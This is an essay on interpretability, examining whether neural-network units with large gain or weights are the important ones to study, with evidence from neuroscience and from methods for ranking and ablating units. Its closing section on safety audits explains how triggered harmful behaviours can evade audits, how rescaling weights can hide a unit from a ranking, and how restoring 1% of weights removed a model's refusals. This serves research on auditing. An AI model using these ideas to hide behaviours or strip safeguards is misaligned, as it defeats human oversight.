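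Qin and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Gong and colleagues in which amplifying certain units that respond to many unrelated things strongly changed a model's behaviour, while removing them had only a modest effect. The units most useful for steering a model may therefore differ from those it can't work without.

### Selective units and units with large weights

A unit can also stand out by responding to only one kind of input. Morcos and colleagues tested in 2018 whether such units matter more than others in image classifiers. They gave each unit a selectivity index,

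(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything has an index of 0, and one that responds to a single class has an index of 1. Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. Highly selective units turned out to matter no more than the others. (In these networks, fixing units at their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero, the reverse of what happens with massive activations.)

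Later the same year, Zhou and colleagues pointed out that overall accuracy can hide large effects on individual classes. If a classifier distinguishes 1,000 classes and removing a unit lowers accuracy on only one of them by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. They found that removing single units often greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes, so a selective unit can be important even if removing it barely changes overall accuracy.

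In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training, instead of removing units afterwards, by adding a term to the loss that discouraged or encouraged selective units. In one network, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and in another, reducing it improved accuracy by about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. Networks that work well can have selective units, but this selectivity doesn't seem to be necessary.

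In language models, large weights can be a misleading guide to a unit's direct effect. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues found units in the last feed-forward layer of several models that had unusually large outgoing weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. These units write mostly in directions that barely affect the output of the model's final matrix, which turns the hidden state into a score for each token.

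These units affect the prediction through normalisation. Suppose the hidden state has a length of 100 and one of these units adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100² + 75²) = 125, so normalisation shrinks the original part to 80%, and every token's score falls in proportion. If the best token led the second-best by 5, it now leads by 4, and the odds between them fall from 148 to 1 to about 55 to 1. The ranking of tokens stays the same, but the model's prediction is less confident. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by holding the normalisation factor fixed while they changed the units, which removed most of the effect.

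In this case, large weights did lead to units with a real function. These units do not decide which word comes next, and measuring only their direct effect on the scores would have suggested that they do nothing. An analyst therefore has to trace the effect of removing a unit through to the end of the model before concluding that the unit is unimportant.

### Recalling a pattern from a few neurons

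In December 2024, Scheler, Schumann and Schumann tested a version of the proposal more directly by activating a few neurons in a computer model instead of removing them. Their model has 1,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory spiking neurons with recurrent connections, so activity can circulate among them. It receives images of the digits 0 to 9. After the network had learned the digits, the researchers stimulated only 5, 10 or 20 neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting pattern across the network matched the intended digit for 8 to 10 of the 10 digits.

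They chose these neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's response reveals about the class of the image. For a response r and a class c, it is

I = Σ p(r, c) log₂ [p(r, c) / (p(r) p(c))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of responses and classes. Mutual information had almost no correlation with a neuron's baseline firing rate, with r = −0.09 before learning and 0.05 after it. Firing rate therefore explained less than 1% of the variation in information. With so weak a relationship, the 20 fastest of the 1,000 excitatory neurons would be expected to include, on average, fewer than one of the 20 most informative.

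A neuron's firing rate can be unrelated to how much information it carries. Suppose a neuron either fires or stays silent, and the ten digits are equally common. Its response carries 0.47 bits of information about the digit if it fires for exactly one digit, 1 bit if it fires for five, and 0.47 bits again if it fires for nine, although it then fires nine times as often as it would for one. If it fires for all ten, its rate is highest but its response carries no information.

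The recall result is partly built into the model, because the learning step concentrates on the high-information neurons and on inhibition. Stimulating the neurons whose connections the model just adjusted to represent a digit is likely to bring that digit back. The experiment shows that a few neurons can be enough to retrieve a pattern, but it does not show that a network trained differently would store its patterns this way.

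The role of the lognormal distribution is also uncertain. A 2019 abstract about this project reported that the effect fails in a Gaussian network, but the later version starts with a Gaussian network. The two findings may be compatible, because learning in the later version skews the distribution, so the network is no longer Gaussian at recall. Even then, the skew would be a result of learning rather than something the network needed beforehand. Blocking the change in shape while allowing the rest of the learning would show whether recall depends on the skew.

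### Stimulating single neurons in animals

Single neurons in a living brain can influence behaviour, though usually only slightly. In 2008, Houweling and Brecht trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex, the whisker area, and then made individual neurons there fire short bursts of spikes. The rats responded more often than in control trials without stimulation, but on average a single neuron triggered a response in only about 5% of trials.

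The effect varied greatly between cells. Stimulating probable excitatory neurons made the rats slightly more likely to respond, while stimulating probable inhibitory neurons had stronger and more variable effects. Doron and colleagues confirmed in 2014 that fast-spiking, probably inhibitory neurons had larger effects than excitatory ones. They also found that rats detected an excitatory neuron's activity more easily when its spikes were irregular or came at a lower frequency, while the number of spikes made no difference.

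A 2018 study by Tanke, Borst and Houweling comes closest to testing gain. They stimulated single neurons while touching a rat's whisker so lightly that the rat only sometimes felt it. Stimulating most excitatory neurons had no effect on detection, but stimulating a small group in the deep layers, the ones that responded most strongly to the whisker, had a strong effect. Stimulating fast-spiking neurons also improved detection. The result supports looking at neurons that respond strongly to the input in question, which are not necessarily those with the highest average firing rate.

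In sensory cortex, choosing the fastest-firing neurons would still work better than choosing at random, because many of them are fast-spiking inhibitory cells. But the advantage would come from their cell type, which has no obvious counterpart in trained networks.

Single neurons can have much broader effects in some conditions. Li, Poo and Dan reported in 2009 that a burst of spikes in one cortical neuron could switch the brain of an anaesthetised rat between a state like slow-wave sleep and one like REM sleep. A small input may be enough to switch a brain that is already close to the boundary between two states, so this effect could depend as much on timing as on which neuron fires.

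Mice detect the stimulation of small groups of neurons more reliably than that of single cells. In 2020, Dalgleish and colleagues used light to activate chosen numbers of excitatory neurons in the barrel cortex of mice. The mice could detect the activity of about 14 neurons, and their performance stopped improving at about 37. This steep rise resembles the sudden collapse of a language model when the last of a few critical units is removed, although the mouse experiment added activity rather than removing it.

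The best evidence that excitability itself matters comes from research on memory. In 2009, Han and colleagues increased the amount of the protein CREB in some neurons of the lateral amygdala, a region involved in fear. Neurons with more CREB are more likely to become part of a new fear memory. Killing those neurons after the mice had learned to fear a sound blocked the memory, while killing a similar number of random neurons did not. In 2014, Yiu and colleagues showed that raising the excitability of neurons by other means also made them more likely to become part of a fear memory, and that artificially activating these neurons was enough to bring the fear back.

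These experiments include a comparison with random neurons, which many studies of language models lack. They show that excitable neurons can be both necessary for a memory and sufficient to retrieve it. But the neurons' role depended on their excitability relative to their neighbours just before learning, which the experimenters had raised artificially. The same neurons might have no special role in a memory formed on another day.

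## From the shape of a distribution to a choice of units to study

The proposal to study high-gain units first combines four claims:

1. Brains and trained networks have similarly skewed distributions of gain.
2. The units in the tail hold much of the total gain.
3. Units with high gain are important, meaning that changing them changes the network's behaviour.
4. Studying the important units explains that behaviour.

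Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A network could have a few units with very high gain that hardly affect its answers. It could also have a few units it can't work without, even though studying them would teach us nothing about how it reaches its answers.

### The case for starting with the tail

Scheler expected signals to spread from fast-firing neurons to their slower neighbours, so that a few neurons would give access to a whole group of features. The fast-firing neurons could also pass the result of a local computation to other areas, and might often be enough on their own for a fast response. In 2014, Buzsáki and Mizuseki described a strongly connected minority of fast-firing neurons as the backbone of the brain's connections, but thought full performance also depends on the slow majority. Their earlier paper, *Preconfigured, skewed distribution of firing rates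 in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex*, had concluded that a highly active minority "dominates information transmission" in cortical networks.

*Computation is concentrated in rich clubs of local cortical networks* reports that the strongest 8.5% of neurons propagated as much information as all the others combined. A lognormal distribution that unequal has a σ* of about 3.9, which is larger than the σ* of any firing-rate distribution that Scheler lists. However, the information measure is statistical. It adds up how much the past activity of two neurons improves predictions of a third neuron's activity, so it doesn't show what would happen if the third neuron fell silent.

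Song and colleagues argued that studying a few strong connections is a reasonable first step, because the heavy tail means that a few connections have much of the power. A sceptic might still compare this to searching under a street light, since thousands of other connections also influence each neuron. Song and colleagues thought their argument worked best if strong connections are spread evenly among neurons, which would support studying strong connections rather than a special group of neurons.

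In language models, the best support for the proposal is that removing a handful of outlier weights or units can disable the whole model.

### What each claim requires

The similarity between brains and networks matters least. If language models had a small group of dominant high-gain units and brains did not, it would still make sense to study that group first. Brain data can only suggest what to expect before anyone measures a network, and researchers have now measured the weights. Most of the measured distributions are close to half-normal, with a few isolated outliers.

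With the distribution of gain that Scheler reports, the top 1% of units would account for only about 4% of total gain. The claim about total gain would hold only if the distribution were much wider or included a few huge outliers.

Linking gain to importance requires a definition of gain that stays the same when someone rescales the weights, and a strong correlation between that gain and the effect of changing a unit. The distribution of gain gives no information about either requirement.

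Finally, a part can be important without explaining much. A computer stops working without its power supply, but the power supply doesn't explain how a spreadsheet adds up a column. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found something similar in five language models. For each of six tasks, they looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of parts responsible for the task. Removing the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that one common method selected for a task reduced accuracy on that task, but by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the parts selected for other tasks.

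Circuits made of individual hidden units were much more specific to their tasks, but they changed from one example to the next. Units that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. A fixed list of important units may therefore explain little about how a model handles a particular input.

The brain may have a similar division. Buzsaki's lecture slides describe a 2016 study with Grosmark of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Fast-firing place cells were rigid and contributed little to newly learned sequences, while slower-firing, more changeable cells contributed more. A researcher studying what the animal had just learned would do better to start with the slower-firing cells.

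### How many important units a gain ranking would find

Suppose that log gain and log importance are jointly normal across units, with correlation r. What share of the 1% most important units are also in the top 1% by gain? Subtracting each mean and dividing by each standard deviation gives two standard normal variables, and the top fraction p = 0.01 lies above z = 2.326 on both. The share is

P(both above z) / p = p + (1/2πp) ∫ from 0 to r of exp(−z²/(1+t)) / √(1−t²) dt.

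This formula depends only on r and the length of the list. The widths of the two distributions don't matter, because stretching a distribution on a log scale doesn't change any unit's rank.

The share of total importance held by the top 1% of units by gain does depend on the width of the importance distribution. By the same reasoning as for the concentration of a lognormal, this share is Φ(rσ − z), where σ is the standard deviation of log importance. It still doesn't depend on the width of the gain distribution. The last column of the table assumes that importance has a σ* of 3.

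| Correlation r | Most important 1% found in top 1% by gain | Most important 1% found in top 10% by gain | Total importance held by top 1% by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 52% | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 99% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 11% |

At a correlation of 0.5, ranking by gain finds 13 times as many of the most important units as choosing at random, but it still misses 87% of them. A longer list helps a lot. At a correlation of 0.9, the top 1% by gain misses almost half of these units, but the top 10% includes nearly all of them.

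A shared lognormal shape is therefore not enough to decide whether to start with high-gain units. Two networks could have the same distributions of gain and importance, but the correlation r between gain and importance could be close to 0 in one and close to 1 in the other.

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) uses basketball as an example. Height helps, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the league. In the jointly normal model, the highest-gain units and the most important units overlap less further out in the tail. If the correlation between gain and importance is 0.5, only about 5% of the most important 0.1% of units are in the top 0.1% by gain.

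Real networks needn't follow this model. One reader of *why the tails come apart*, an earlier version of the essay, pointed out that parts of a financial market may be nearly uncorrelated in ordinary times and then crash together. Massive activations could produce a similar pattern, with a few units extreme in both gain and importance even though the two are only weakly related among the other units. The correlation across all units would then understate how well ranking units by gain identifies the outliers.

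Few researchers have measured r, and it seems to depend on training. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) used a game-theoretic method to estimate each unit's contribution in small networks. When a network had just enough units for its task, about 50, the size of a unit's weights had almost no correlation with its importance. The correlation rose with the number of spare units. It was high at every network size when training included an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and so discourages large ones that don't help with the task. A correlation measured in one network is therefore a poor guide to the correlation in another.

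### Units or directions

Ranking units also assumes that they are the right things to rank. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, a fixed pattern of activation across many units. These directions have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in two dimensions, whose directions are 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are active at strength 1, reading along the first feature's direction gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1. Features two steps apart interfere more. The reading is then 1 + cos 144° = 0.19, so the first feature almost disappears. This interference is tolerable if it is rare. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then another feature is active on only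 about 4% of the inputs where a given feature is active. A ranking of the two units would not show which of the five features mattered most.

A unit can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. Two features can have perpendicular directions, each along its own unit. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each unit respond to both features, but there are still only two features for two units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by how much the directions overlap and whether a decoder can still recover each feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that methods designed to undo superposition can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition, so their success doesn't prove it either.

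If an important feature is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, removing one coordinate weakens it by only about 0.02%. Every unit would then look unimportant when tested one at a time, so it would make sense to rank directions instead of units.

Individual units can still be useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. About 200 hidden units in the feed-forward blocks were enough to reproduce almost all of the behaviour, and circuits built from sparse autoencoder features needed about as many features. Circuits built from the blocks' outputs, where the activation function does not act on each coordinate separately, needed about 100 times as many elements as those built from hidden units.

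Directions from sparse autoencoders are not automatically better. Shi's team cites work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from a random start scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests. It therefore seems reasonable to rank units inside feed-forward blocks, and to rank directions in the hidden state, which has no natural axes.

### Ways of ranking units

An analyst can estimate the importance of units in several ways, from reading stored weights to removing each unit in turn. The table compares how much computation each method needs for a model with n units. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 458,752 hidden units in its feed-forward blocks.

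| Ranking | Cost | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Reading the weights | Ignores the input; changes with rescaling |
| Activation size | One run per example | Ignores the effect on later layers; changes with rescaling |
| Activation × outgoing norm | One run per example | Ignores how later layers use the result |
| Gradient attribution | A few runs per example | Assumes a straight-line response |
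| Integrated gradients | Several times as many runs | Depends on the chosen starting point and path |
| Direct ablation | About n runs per example | Misses units that back each other up |
| Learned mask | Often thousands of training steps | Depends on the training objective |

#### Norms and activations

Norms can mislead when a unit acts mainly through normalisation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that in one version of GPT-2 Medium, the unit with the most uniform direct effect on next-token scores had the 15th-largest norm. In models fine-tuned to run without normalisation, the same units kept their large norms even though the mechanism that gave them their effect was gone (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025).

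Multiplying a unit's activation by the norm of its outgoing weights corrects part of the problem. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) justifies this product by noting that activation measures only how strongly a unit responds, while the norm measures only its potential influence. The product also stays the same when the unit is rescaled. But it would still rank the GPT-2 unit too highly for its effect on the choice between tokens, because it doesn't account for what the rest of the model does with the unit's output.

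#### Gradients and ablation

Gradient attribution multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between two inputs by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This takes much less computation than removing units one at a time, but it assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over several points between the two inputs.

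For example, suppose two units each have an activation of 1, and the model's output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the output at 1, and the derivative is zero for both, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Integrated gradients, with both activations rising together from 0, gives each unit half the credit. A single ablation correctly measures the effect of removing one unit, but it doesn't show that the pair is unimportant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the same point about redundancy in general.

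Units that oppose each other cause a different error. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two hidden units accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The effect of a later unit on that preference was approximately

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the main units carry no signal about the answer, and −1 when that signal is reversed. Of the 81 later units and directions they tested, 52 had a negative γ and so acted as counterweights to the main units, while 16 had a positive one.

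An ordinary ablation can miss a counterweight. If own is 3 and γ is −3, the unit has no effect in the normal model, but it adds 3 once the main signal disappears. Counterweights also make the main units look weaker. If a main unit adds 10 and a counterweight subtracts 3 in response, removing the main unit lowers the result by only 7, which is the correct net effect but understates the unit's direct contribution of 10.

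#### Tests against known circuits

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use a known circuit and tested ranking methods on it. The model had to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John gives away an apple, it should answer that Mary gets it. The score was the probability that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, so random rankings should score about 0.5. Those in the test happened to score 0.44.

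The best form of integrated gradients scored 0.81, and simpler gradient methods scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on connections. Directly replacing each connection's activation scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing connections one at a time fails to predict the effect of changing several together. A score that far below 0.5 may also reflect a systematic problem, because reversing the ranking would have given 0.72. On GPT-2, direct replacement was the best method or close to it, so the result from one small model doesn't show that ablation is generally worse.

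Newer comparisons give less reason to trust any single ranking. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each combination of method and metric found a different, incomplete part of the known circuit for the name task. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with RelP, another gradient-based method, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks.

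Learning the ranking directly may work better. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, trained a mask that keeps the top k parts of a model and replaces the activations of the rest, with k chosen at random at each step. The method scored 5.6 on MIB's public leaderboard, against 1.95 for the next entry. This score averages how strongly the retained parts favour the right answer compared with the whole model, so values far above 1 mean that the selected circuits exaggerate the model's preference, possibly because they leave out parts that oppose the right answer. On a second measure, which gives higher scores to small circuits that keep the right answer, the method sometimes did slightly worse than integrated gradients.

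### Designing a sound search

A good search starts with a specific behaviour and a way to measure it. For ordinary hidden units, the change in activation times the derivative of that measure with respect to the activation is a suitable first ranking score, because rescaling a unit doesn't affect it. Comparing the ranking with a learned mask would help catch errors specific to gradients.

The next step is to intervene on the top-ranked units, one at a time and in groups, since some units matter only when others are also missing. Replacing their activations with values from a comparable input is usually better than setting them to zero, because those are values the model would normally encounter.

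The results need at least two kinds of control. The first is a random set of the same size and type, drawn from the same layers. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), removing hidden states selected for their role lowered accuracy, but removing random hidden states lowered it by almost the same amount. The second is a set of units that causes the same general damage when disturbed. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) compared a selected group of units with a much larger group that raised perplexity equally. Grammar scores still fell more when the selected group was disturbed, which is better evidence for a specific role than a fall in grammar scores alone.

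An analyst must also sample units outside the top of the ranking. Suppose an analyst tests the top 1% of units in Llama 3.1 8B, then 300 random units from the rest, and finds no important ones among the 300. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of the remaining units are important, but that limit is still about 4,500 units, roughly as many as in the top 1%. Lowering it to 45 units would take about 30,000 tests.

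Dividing the ranking into bands makes sampling more efficient, because the analyst can test more units just below the cut-off and fewer near the bottom. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) uses bands to test individual weights in image classifiers, measuring how much accuracy depends on each band. In a language model, the analyst could use the same tests to estimate how strongly rank correlates with importance, and therefore how many important units fall below the cut-off.

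The whole procedure then needs repeating on another model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined units linked to identifying who performs an action. Removing them lowered performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but by only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many weights.

### What a safety audit of the tail would miss

The tail is the right place to study how easily a few corrupted weights could disable a model. But auditors often have other questions, such as whether a model has a hidden harmful behaviour, and the units responsible for that may look ordinary on average.

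Suppose one unit adds 5 to the score of a harmful answer, but only on one text in 10,000. Its average contribution is 0.0005. A unit that adds 0.1 on every text would have an average 200 times larger and so rank higher, even if it only supplied a constant. An auditor who tested 10,000 random texts would also have a 37% chance of never seeing the trigger. Finding this kind of unit means ranking units by their largest effect on any input and, more importantly, testing inputs that are likely to provoke the behaviour.

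A harmful behaviour could also depend on a direction that many units share, or on several units that can replace one another. A unit that counteracts others might seem inactive during the audit, then change the model's answers after fine-tuning weakens the units it opposes. If the audit ranked units by weight norm or raw activation, someone could move a unit out of the tail by rescaling its weights, without changing what the model does.

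A small fraction of the parameters can still control a behaviour that matters for safety. Arora, Acharya and their colleagues restored 1% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their values before instruction training. The model stopped refusing harmful requests but kept most of its other abilities. They chose these weights using a ranking trained on refusals, and the method did not require the weights to be large.
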